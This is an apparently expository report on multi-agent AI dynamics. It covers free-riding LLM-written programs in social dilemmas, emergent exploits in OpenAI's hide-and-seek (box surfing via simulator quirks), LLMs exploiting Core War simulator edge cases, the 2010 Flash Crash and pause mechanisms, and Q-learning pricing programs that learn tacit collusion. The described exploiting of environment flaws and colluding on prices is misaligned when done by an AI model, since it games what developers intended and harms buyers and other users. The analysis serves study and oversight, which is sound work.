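Collective instructions won only in the fishery with groups of four, for two likely reasons. Cooperation brings the largest gains in that game, and small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective programs by chance. If half the population is collective, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only collective programs, which earn so much that others copy them. For a group of 64, the chance is practically zero.

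Agents also recover less of their own contribution in larger groups. With a multiplier of 2, a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four and about 3 per cent in a group of 64. In the larger groups, Claude's exploitative programs took over the public goods game in 14 generations on average, while in the smaller groups no combination reached 75 per cent within 200 generations. Making cooperation more rewarding may not help if the programs don't respond to it. When the researchers raised the multiplier to 3 in the second analysis, the results were much the same.

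The later version of the study used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and had users compare payoffs in pairs. In groups of 64, the most common programs in the public goods game and the collective risk dilemma were now GPT's selfish ones instead of Claude's. Welfare was still lower in large groups. In a test with 16 games per generation, welfare in the public goods game was 63 per cent for groups of four and 4 per cent for groups of 64. Which brand becomes most common therefore depends on which others are available, but the harm in large groups does not seem to depend on one particular model.

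### Inspection and rules for providers

Reading a program before release can reveal much about how it will behave. One of GPT's selfish programs, for example, defects in the first and last rounds, and stops cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of its opponents cooperate. But the program does what its user asked for, and the user may well be better off with it. If one provider refuses to offer it, users can go to another. In the ten-user example, a single free-rider nets 2.7 while each of the nine contributors nets 1.7, so even nine careful providers out of ten cannot stop free-riding from spreading.

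Instructions don't reliably predict behaviour either. The later version found that, in the fishery, programs written to be "collective" behaved more like the selfish programs than like those written to be "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial".

Willis and colleagues suggest that developers build a bias towards collective welfare into their models, through training or default instructions. This makes an assistant less useful to its own user, so it probably needs a rule that binds every provider. In the ten-user example, a fine of more than 0.7 would deter a user who works out the gain from switching. To deter users who copy whoever is better off in their group, the fine would have to exceed 1, because free-riders would otherwise still be better off. If a regulator caught only one free-rider in five, the fine would have to exceed 5 to average more than 1 per free-rider, and the four who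 escaped it would still look worth copying.

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* proves a more general limit. If contracts cannot distinguish all the circumstances that may matter later, no common mechanism can remove all loss of welfare. The paper therefore argues for agents that also give weight to other people's welfare.

### Who meets whom

Free-riders do better within every group, but they may still do worse overall. Suppose one group of ten has nine contributors and another has one. Averaged over both groups, contributors net 1.46 and free-riders 0.54, because most contributors are in the group with the large pool. Users will switch to free-riding if they compare results within their own group, but to contributing if they compare averages across both groups. Contributors do better on average only as long as they keep meeting one another. With these payoffs, a contributor's partners must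 be at least 26 percentage points more likely to contribute than a free-rider's partners are.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of the population can decide which model spreads. In the study's game, six agents with 40 units each have ten rounds to raise 120 units between them, and if they fail they may lose everything they kept. Qwen3-235B typically paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last, whether or not the group still needed the money. The researchers used the measured payoffs to calculate which models would spread by imitation. In a population of only one group of six, imitation favours Qwen, which tends to keep slightly more than its partners. When failure carries a 90 per cent risk of loss, groups selected by imitation reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for groups of models picked at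 random.

In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, imitation instead favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Gemini almost always contributed exactly its share. This does not contradict Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the groups themselves. Here the groups stay small, and a model that often causes its own group to fail can fall behind models in groups that succeed.

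*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* let the written strategies of 50 GPT-4o agents evolve on various networks for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted, but its stability depended heavily on the pattern of connections in the network.

### Reputation, punishment and contracts

Work on reputation among language-model agents goes back to *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), which describes a donor game with 12 agents. The agents meet in changing pairs, and one member of each pair can give resources to the other, who receives double the amount. No pair meets twice, but the donor sees what the recipient last gave, what the agent who received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds the richer half of the agents survive, and six new agents write strategies based on the survivors' advice. Vallinder and Hughes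 suggest reading this selection as users replacing assistants that do worse than the ones their peers use.

Claude's populations cooperated more than GPT's or Gemini's, but even Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in only three of five runs. In the first generation, its agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of their resources in the successful runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. This suggests a tipping point, though five runs are too few to establish one. A shorter history weakened cooperation. Letting agents spend their own resources to destroy some of a partner's helped Claude but hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash, which used the option in 14 per cent of encounters, compared with 0.06 per cent for Claude.

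The design cannot separate the effect of selection from any tendency of new agents to make advice more or less generous when they rewrite it. Pilgrim and colleagues address this problem with their random-replacement control. Other studies have changed the game or the source of reputation. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), a forerunner of the study with hundreds of agents, had models write programs to play a repeated two-player dilemma. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) let self-interested agents gossip about one another. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), the result shows that gossip can sustain cooperation.

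In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies, using six models in four social dilemmas. They told every agent to maximise its own points, then simulated users moving to better-scoring models. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rules of the game | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
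| One game, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that can play on agents' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between agents | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under the last three sets of rules, switching users made cooperation nearly complete, because defectors no longer earned the most. Reputation helped the equal mix of models much less. The mix scored 0.32 when agents saw a partner's record and 0.23 when they also saw the records of that partner's partners, although longer histories had helped in the donor game. The researchers could not simulate switching under reputation. Their games had only two or three players, so it is uncertain whether contracts or mediators would work as well in groups of 64. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these rules.

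### Whether users choose by payoff

Price, habit and brand affect which assistant real users choose, and many users cannot see how well other people's assistants perform. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, and they treat its results as signs of risk rather than forecasts.

Their later version varies how strongly payoffs affect copying, which shows how much the objection could matter. If users ignored payoffs, about half would end up with collective programs. In the public goods game with groups of four, weak attention to payoffs leaves 53 per cent of users with collective programs, and attention sixteen times stronger leaves 18 per cent. In groups of 64, the figures are 23 and 4 per cent. Weak attention therefore helps preserve cooperation in small groups, but in large groups it still leaves welfare at only 19 per cent of the possible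 range. In the fishery with groups of four, however, stronger attention raised welfare from 83 to 94 per cent by favouring Gemini's selfish programs, which do well there even when they play one another.

The model may be a poor fit for consumers who rarely compare assistants. It fits much better for a company that runs many agents, measures what each one earns and replaces those that earn least.

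## Hide-and-seek: strategies that arise from competition

In a contest between learners, a winning strategy often works only until the other side learns to counter it, whereas free-riding in the public goods game stayed ahead no matter how many players adopted it. *Self-play* deliberately uses this by training an agent against copies of itself, its own older versions or other agents that are also learning. Programs trained this way mastered backgammon, Go and the video game StarCraft II. Because the opponents improve along with the learner, it keeps facing new problems of roughly the right difficulty without anyone having to write them.

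Self-play also makes the outcome hard to predict. Because the opponent is learning too, each strategy's average score keeps changing, and one that used to win may start to lose. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*, or the moving-target problem. It can lead agents to strategies that their developers never thought of.

### Hide-and-seek in six stages

In OpenAI's well-known hide-and-seek experiment, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated world with walls and rooms, where agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The seekers had to stand still at the start of each game while the hiders prepared. The hiders then received +1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents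 also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area.

The reward covered nothing else. It did not mention boxes, ramps or shelters, but the agents went through six stages:

| Stage | Team | Strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Run away and chase | From early on |
| 2 | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Use a ramp to climb into the shelter | About 100 million |
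| 4 | Hiders | Lock the ramps far away before building | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | Climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders | Lock every box before the seekers can move | Later still |

In the fifth stage, seekers exploited a quirk of the simulator that let agents move by applying a force to their own bodies even when they were not touching the ground. A seeker could therefore stand on a box, hold on to it and push itself along, carrying the box with it. The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The hiders' defence against ramps had worked for about 270 million games before the seekers got round it, and the rules had not changed.

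Agents found other flaws. Some hiders took a box as a shield and kept running, which the penalty for leaving the play area was meant to prevent. Others used errors in the simulator's collision handling to force ramps out of the world, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. OpenAI admits in its account of the project that it had not known the environment would support some of the six strategies.

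Competition seems to have been essential. When OpenAI trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations, the agents pushed objects about with no apparent purpose and did not build shelters. Testing a hider alone would be similarly uninformative, because without a seeker it has nothing to hide from.

How many stages appeared depended on the training setup. Runs that used less experience for each update did not reach the fourth stage in the number of games allowed, and agents in worlds with less random variation went through fewer stages. A developer who ran only a small pilot could therefore have missed the later strategies.

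### Ducking and feinting

Two years earlier, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had found that simulated agents, some human-shaped and some four-legged, learned skills that were not directly rewarded. The agents competed in four one-on-one games: racing to opposite goals, trying to get past a blocker, wrestling in a ring and taking penalty kicks. They generally gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat. One runner learned to duck under the blocker's raised arms. A kicker darted left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper, and a wrestler at the edge of the ring stepped aside when its opponent charged.

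These rewards were less sparse than those in hide-and-seek. A body that cannot stand will rarely win by accident, so for the first 10 to 15 per cent of training the agents also earned points for basics such as moving forward and staying upright. Goalkeepers got a bonus for touching the ball and another for still standing at the end. But the points for basics do not explain the clever moves. When Bansal and colleagues kept awarding these points throughout training, wrestlers learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and they lost to wrestlers that had trained mainly to win.

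The choice of training opponents also mattered. Human-shaped wrestlers that always trained against the latest version of their opponent won 25 per cent of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways. Those that trained against random versions from the more recent half of the opponent's history won 63 per cent. Agents that trained for a long time against one learning opponent became too specialised, and their win rates swung up and down as each adjusted to the other.

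### Programs that fight for memory

In more recent work, a language model writes the competing strategies as programs. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project of MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a 1984 game called Core War. In the game, programs called warriors share one block of memory and try to crash one another. The memory holds instructions and data together, so a warrior can overwrite its rival's code, copy itself elsewhere or rewrite itself as it runs.

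The method starts with one warrior, *w*₀. In each round *t*, a search looks for the warrior that does best on average in a battle with all the earlier champions:

*w*ₜ = arg max over *w* of E[Fitness(*w*; *w*₀, …, *w*ₜ₋₁)].

E is the average over random starting positions in memory. A battle between *N* warriors awards *N* points in total at a steady rate, split equally among the warriors still running. If one of two warriors crashes the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5. A warrior therefore gains both by surviving and by eliminating others.

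GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, proposes the changes to the code. The search sorts the resulting warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each kind. This preserves unusual warriors that may lead to better ones later. When the researchers put all warriors in a single category, the search did worse.

The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones, but each evolved warrior did so against only 27.9 per cent on average, because most had learned mainly to beat one opponent.

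The researchers then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors and tested the champions on 317 human-written programs. With more rounds, the champions did better against opponents they had not trained against. One of them beat 80 per cent of the human programs and tied with another 4 per cent.

Keeping old opponents in the search also reduced cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that prepares only for the last winning move can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning every round without becoming any harder to beat. Kumar and colleagues counted trios of warriors that beat one another in such a circle, and found 77 per cent fewer when the search used up to ten past champions than when it used only the latest one.

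### Novelty or convergence

In *Digital Red Queen*, champions from separate runs performed more alike against the same human-written opponents as the rounds went on. Their source code remained as varied as before, so they were doing similar things in different ways. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The convergence was weak enough to show up only in statistics over many runs, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

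The method itself causes some of the slowdown within each run. A new champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth, so the task changes less each round. This does not explain why separate runs became more alike.

The language model's habits may be part of the reason. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row and kept every valid version, with no contest to select among them. In 87 per cent of the sequences, more than 93 per cent of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A traditional method that replaced random pieces of code did not get stuck in this way. However, this repetition was in the code, where *Digital Red Queen* found no convergence. Repeating the Core War runs with random changes instead of a language model would help separate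 the two explanations, though the search would be much slower.

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) entered eight language models in 1,680 tournaments across six programming games. Between rounds, each model could read the logs and edit its code. In the one game where the researchers measured variety, a model's programs from separate tournaments became less alike with every round, even against the same opponent. This seems to conflict with the previous experiment, but the two results are compatible because the measure compared the text of the programs, not how they played. Codebases also grew messier over time, which would make them look different whether or not their strategies were new.

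An arms race can also level off. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), language models alternately improved written rules for cooperators and free-riders. Over 30 generations the cooperators' score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and the free-riders' from 0.177 to 0.782, and the two sides then stayed about level.

There is little evidence here that competition alone keeps producing new strategies indefinitely. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, warn that self-play often gets stuck on one decent strategy, and that an agent that loses whatever it does has nothing to learn from. In their game of tag between simulated cars, the best results came from a version that asked a language model for new kinds of strategy and kept the strongest ones. *Neural MMO* (2019), a study of agents in a large multiplayer world, argues that competition magnifies the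 challenges an environment already offers but cannot replace them. Baker and colleagues likewise thought their game would probably not yield more than six stages without changes. Software and markets offer far more to exploit than a room of boxes, so we can infer little about them from a limit found in a small game.

### Tests and patches that go out of date

If opponents keep learning, an agent's good test result can become obsolete even though the agent has not changed. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem in a capture-the-flag game between teams of three simulated boats, in which language models wrote the strategies as programs. A method that always tested its programs on the same opponents produced programs that won 78 per cent of games against those opponents and 34 per cent against five unfamiliar ones. The paper's own method added each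 new champion to the test, and its programs won 74 per cent of games against the first group and 62 per cent against the second.

Besides using fresh opponents, the new method gave more weight to the hardest opponents and played more games before choosing a champion. Scores from three games per opponent had almost no correlation with scores from 20 to 40 games. When Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time, removing the longer tests hurt performance more than going back to fixed opponents, although they ran each comparison only once. Some failures that seem to result from a changing opponent may instead come from too short a test.

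Agents' behaviour can also change without affecting their average scores. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is always the other's loss, so if both teams improve equally, their average rewards stay the same. OpenAI warns that reward alone can't show whether agents are improving together or have stopped learning. A developer who watched only average reward could have missed a new strategy that the other team quickly learned to counter.

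Adding competitors makes the winner less certain. In *CodeClash*, the winner of a Core War round differed from the previous winner 18.2 per cent of the time with two players and 48.4 per cent with six. Part of this increase comes simply from having more players, since the figures would be 50 and 83 per cent if every player had an equal chance in each round. Still, a one-on-one test would have made the leader's position look much safer than it was in the larger group.

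Patching flaws in the environment raises a similar difficulty. Kumar and colleagues had to modify their Core War simulator because language models exploited edge cases, such as numbers that grew astronomically large. Fixing a flaw removes one way to win and makes the remaining ways more valuable, and agents that continue to train will adapt to the repaired environment. The hiders had much the same effect in the fourth stage when they locked the ramps away, because the seekers then stood to gain from any other way over the wall.

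But a well-chosen rule can help a great deal. In a grid-world contest from *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, attackers did much worse once an attack required several of them to coordinate, even though the defenders' instructions stayed the same. Designers still have to let the attackers adapt to such a change before judging whether it works.

### Developers who owned every agent

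These experiments were easy to control in one respect, because the researchers owned all the agents and the world they competed in. They could record every game, stop training at any point, go back to an earlier version or start again under different rules. Baker and colleagues repeated hide-and-seek in several kinds of world. Core War programs run only on a simulated machine, so even the most aggressive one cannot damage a real computer. But the developers had no way to know the later strategies in advance. They learned about box surfing by continuing training until it appeared.

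In a sealed game, such a surprise does no harm and may be useful. Kumar and colleagues suggest using the same kind of contest to find weaknesses in a system before release. Their setup is simpler than most real populations, however, because past champions never change and only one new warrior adapts at a time. They did not study groups in which everyone adapts at once, which they leave to future work.

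Language models already influence the training of models at other companies. *Environment Duels* (2026) describes how models write coding problems, mathematical exercises and practice environments that later models train on, and how some of this material reaches other companies through public collections. A developer can stop its own training and restart it with different data, but it cannot make its competitors do the same, nor can it undo what their models have already learned.

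## The Flash Crash of May 2010: trading programs reacting to one another

Trading programs in a financial market belong to rival firms, and no firm can switch off another's, whereas the developers of hide-and-seek could stop all their agents at any moment. In the *Flash Crash* on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs helped to drive the main US share indices down by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, and prices then recovered almost as fast. Staff of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

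### Thirteen minutes of selling

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect against a fall in shares they own. Bad news about European government debt had unsettled traders all day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion, so a large sale would lower the price more than usual.

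At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size or larger, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time.

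High-frequency traders probably bought the first contracts. Their programs trade very often but hold little at any moment. Together these firms built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, while the fund's program was still selling. The E-mini fell by about 3 per cent in those four minutes. Other firms bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares to profit from the gap between the two prices, and their selling spread the fall to the stock market.

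By 2:45 there were hardly any buyers left. In 14 seconds the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely by passing them back and forth, and ended up holding only about 200 more. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. Standing buy orders dropped to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The main indices closed about 3 per cent down on the day.

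### How the selling sped itself up

A rule that limits a selling program to 9 per cent of the trading volume looks cautious. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does, and the program's own sales count towards the volume, it settles at about 989 contracts a minute. A tester would find nothing wrong with the program.

But whoever buys those contracts may sell them on, and the resales count as volume too. Suppose each contract that the program sells changes hands *k* more times within the minute. If *V* is the last minute's volume, the next minute's volume is

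*V*ₙₑₓₜ = 10,000 + 0.09(1 + *k*)*V*.

The factor 0.09(1 + *k*) plays the same role as *g* in the booksellers' loop, and it exceeds 1 once *k* is above about 10. The table shows how many contracts the program sells each minute if the volume was 10,000 just before it started.

| Minute | Each contract resold once | Each contract resold 15 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,062 | 2,196 |
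| 3 | 1,091 | 4,062 |
| 4 | 1,096 | 6,750 |
| 5 | 1,097 | 10,619 |

In the last column, the program sells faster and faster even though nobody new wants to buy. Its rule uses volume to measure how much the market can absorb, but most of the volume here is the same contracts being traded back and forth. The joint report warns that high volume is an unreliable sign of willing buyers, especially when prices are volatile.

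The real program sped up, selling about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause (2,700 a minute) and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes after it (6,700 a minute). Resales were probably only part of the reason, since frightened investors were also trading more. The program sold fastest while prices were rising, which is evidence against blaming the crash on the 9 per cent rule alone. Accelerating sales could crash the market only when there were too few buyers.

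Falling prices created a second feedback loop. Many small investors had left *stop-loss orders*, which are instructions to a broker to sell once a price falls to a set level, so each fall could set off more sales. A seller who holds back when the price is low weakens such a loop, but the fund's program sold regardless of price.

The Flash Crash did not require learning or imitation. The trading programs followed mostly fixed rules, and people made some of the important decisions. The crash shows what can happen when programs react to one another, as the booksellers' programs did, but it is not evidence about agents that change their strategies or copy successful ones.

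### Whether high-frequency traders were to blame

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 6 May and the three days before. The trades came from more than 15,000 accounts, 16 of which they classified as high-frequency traders based on how those accounts behaved on the first three days. They then measured how this group's holdings moved with the price from second to second, and found no significant change in the pattern while the price was collapsing.

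The high-frequency traders were also too small to stop the fall. Together they held no more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. During the 13 minutes of decline, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought.

This is evidence against the idea that high-frequency traders caused the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour, but they may still have made it worse by trading as usual. Shortly before the pause, they sold off about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further, while slower intermediaries, whom Kirilenko and colleagues call market makers, kept theirs until after the pause. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders made 34 per cent of the sales that filled standing buy orders at the best price, but 55 per cent of the last hundred contracts sold this way before the price dropped. This means they often removed the last buyers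 at a given price. They did much the same on 6 May, when few new buyers were arriving to replace the ones they removed.

Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the link between holdings and prices, because each affects the other. If they are right that the pattern did not change, a tester who had watched these programs on a calm day would have predicted quite well how they behaved in the crash, but not that a crash would happen.

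Their study does not independently confirm the regulators' account, which drew partly on an early version of the study. Other researchers emphasise different causes. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, saw no single culprit and noted that sellers were struggling to find buyers before the big order arrived. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found warning signs in the hours before the crash. Order flow was unusually "toxic", meaning it tended to leave intermediaries with losses. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual trade between E-minis and the matching stock fund may have broken down, which would have cut the E-mini off from buyers elsewhere.

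Analysts even disagree about how the fund sold. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program only placed orders that waited for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. In 2015 US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. Fake orders can scare buyers away, but it is hard to say how much his affected the market that afternoon. Most of these explanations are compatible, since a market already short of buyers is easier for any large seller to upset.

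### Why a five-second pause could work

The exchange designed its safeguard for chains of stop orders, in which one sale pushes the price down far enough to trigger the next. If such a chain would move the E-mini more than 6 index points, about 0.6 per cent at that day's low, trading pauses. During the pause, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets the restarting price.

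In the model of two servers, a pause did little because the agents resumed with the same rule and the same strength of response. In the E-mini market, however, prices had been moving so fast that longer-term buyers were unable or unwilling to step in, and the pause gave them time to do so. Prices began to recover promptly after the pause, even though the original seller's program kept running for more than five minutes. The low price might have attracted buyers anyway, but the timing suggests that the pause probably helped.

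Several conditions made the five-second pause possible. All E-mini trading took place on one electronic platform, so a single pause applied to every program, whoever owned it. The exchange could use its own order book to calculate when to pause trading, without knowing why the price was falling. The pause also did almost no harm, because the contracts could still be traded when it ended.

The stock market had no common pause. Many firms had built pauses into their own programs, and at about 2:45 the sudden fall in prices triggered many of them at once. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether their systems could cope and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together the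 pauses removed buyers that the rest of the market needed.

Some orders to sell at any price were then matched with *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at, and shares sold for a penny. Some orders to buy were filled the same way, at prices of up to $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels. Much of this happened while the E-mini was already recovering, so the pause in E-mini trading had not controlled the market for individual securities. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening. The SEC and the exchanges then introduced a trial rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

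AI agents on the open internet mostly lack these conditions. No central authority can pause them all, and there is no equivalent of a share price that quickly shows when something is wrong. A sudden burst of messages between agents might be a runaway loop or ordinary heavy traffic.

Stopping can also cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave staff unable to use either the old system or the new one, and a robotaxi that stops to wait for confirmation can block a street, as Waymo found. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash because they held the records and had the authority to do it, but no one can undo the leak of a password.

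A few companies could do part of what an exchange does when it pauses trading. A firm that supplies the model behind a million agents can suspend them all at once, and a payment network can hold suspicious transfers. But agents that use other models or networks would keep running. If those agents depend on services from the suspended ones, the suspension could hurt them, much as the trading firms' private pauses hurt the stock market.

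### Official warnings about AI traders

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that firms relying on a few AI models or data sets might take similar positions and act in similar ways, according to Finextra. This could leave fewer traders willing to buy when others want to sell.

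Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, told Parliament in October that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in markets, though he listed herding among the possible risks (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was running simulations and rejecting a parliamentary committee's charge that it had a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

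Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that the Bank was using the simulations, in work with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding. She also asked whether an agent's objectives could include the public interest, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Her evidence suggested that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she thought this could change quickly.

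The warnings became more frequent that November. Hall now said that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility, threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, and even collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the Financial Policy Committee had examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. In the United States, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised the case of traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data, and warned that agents could move deposits out of a bank faster than it can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

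None of these warnings describes a crash that AI agents have caused, but they suggest a weakness in relying on pauses. The pause in 2010 helped because it gave some investors time to judge that the E-mini was cheap and buy it. If most investors consult similar models that all recommend selling, a pause gives them time to decide to sell.

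## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

In the Flash Crash, programs reacting to one another drove prices to levels almost nobody wanted. Pricing programs can also hold prices steady at a high level, which benefits sellers at buyers' expense. Competition authorities have long punished sellers who agree to keep prices high. The newer worry is that programs can reach the same result by trial and error, without an agreement or an instruction to cooperate.

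### The gain from undercutting

Economists study this problem with the *Bertrand game*, in which sellers set prices at the same time in each of many rounds, and buyers then choose. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which two sellers offer similar but not identical products. If each unit costs $1 to supply and there are 100 potential buyers, some of whom buy nothing when prices are high, the results for one round are roughly as follows.

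| First seller's price | Second seller's price | Buyers | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 47 and 47 | $22 and $22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 37 and 37 | $34 and $34 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | 62 and 22 | $41 and $20 |

The Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge $1.47, which is the competitive price. A company that owned both sellers would charge $1.92. But if one seller charges $1.92, the other earns most by charging $1.66, so the high price would not survive a single round. (If the products were identical, every buyer would go to the cheaper seller, and competition would push the price almost down to cost.)

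Sellers can keep the price high if the game is repeated and they react to past prices. Suppose that after any cut both sellers charge $1.47 for one round and then return to $1.92. A seller that cuts its price gains $7 in the first round and loses $12 in the second, so the cut loses money overall. Charging $1.47 in the second round is also the other seller's best move, because the best reply to a price of $1.47 is $1.47.

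### Learning to punish a price cut

Calvano and colleagues gave this market to two programs that used Q-learning. Such a program keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit each action will bring in each situation, now and later. Here the actions were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. When a program charges price *a* in situation *s*, earns a profit *π* and arrives in situation *s*′, it changes one entry:

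*Q*ₙₑₓₜ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* · [*π* + *δ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where the maximum is over all prices *a*′ that it could charge next. The learning rate *α* determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and *δ* is the weight of the next round's profit relative to this round's. In the paper's main example *α* is 0.15 and *δ* is 0.95.

Suppose both sellers have been charging $1.92. Earning $34 in every round is worth 34/(1 − 0.95) = 680. With the one-round punishment described above, a cut to $1.66 is worth 41 + 0.95 × 22 + 0.95² × 680, or about 676. If the entry for the cut in a program's table is 685, trying the cut once lowers it to about 683.6, and after five tries it is below 680. From then on the program keeps its price at $1.92 unless it is experimenting. The program can learn this only because its table has separate entries for "both prices were high"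 and "one seller cut". A program with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a cut, so its rival can cut without being punished.

In the experiment, no one gave the programs a punishment rule. They started by choosing prices at random and did so less and less often as a run went on. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by

*Δ* = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-profit maximum − competitive profit),

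which is 0 under competition and 1 if the sellers do as well as a monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, *Δ* averaged between 70 and 90 per cent. In the main example it was 85 per cent, or about $32 a round in the table above.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that a price cut would be profitable. To test this, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, forced one to cut its price for one round, and then let it follow its learned strategy again. The other program lowered its price in the next round, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven rounds. The cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small cut, both programs went below the forced price before raising their prices again, which is hard to explain as a simple drift back to the old level.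 When the programs had no memory, their extra profit shrank to little more than would result from the limited set of prices they could choose from.

The programs never learned to punish a price cut forever. Both were still experimenting, so one of them would sooner or later have cut its price by chance, and permanent punishment would have trapped them both at low prices. The strategies that survived were those that returned to high prices after a punishment. Unlike the booksellers' loop, this one damps deviations, but it keeps prices high, which is bad for buyers. If an authority forced a price cut for one day, prices would climb back. In 92 per cent of runs, the programs returned to their usual prices from every possible pair of prices.

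More competition weakened the effect but did not remove it. *Δ* fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. It also fell below 60 per cent when one seller entered and left the market at random.

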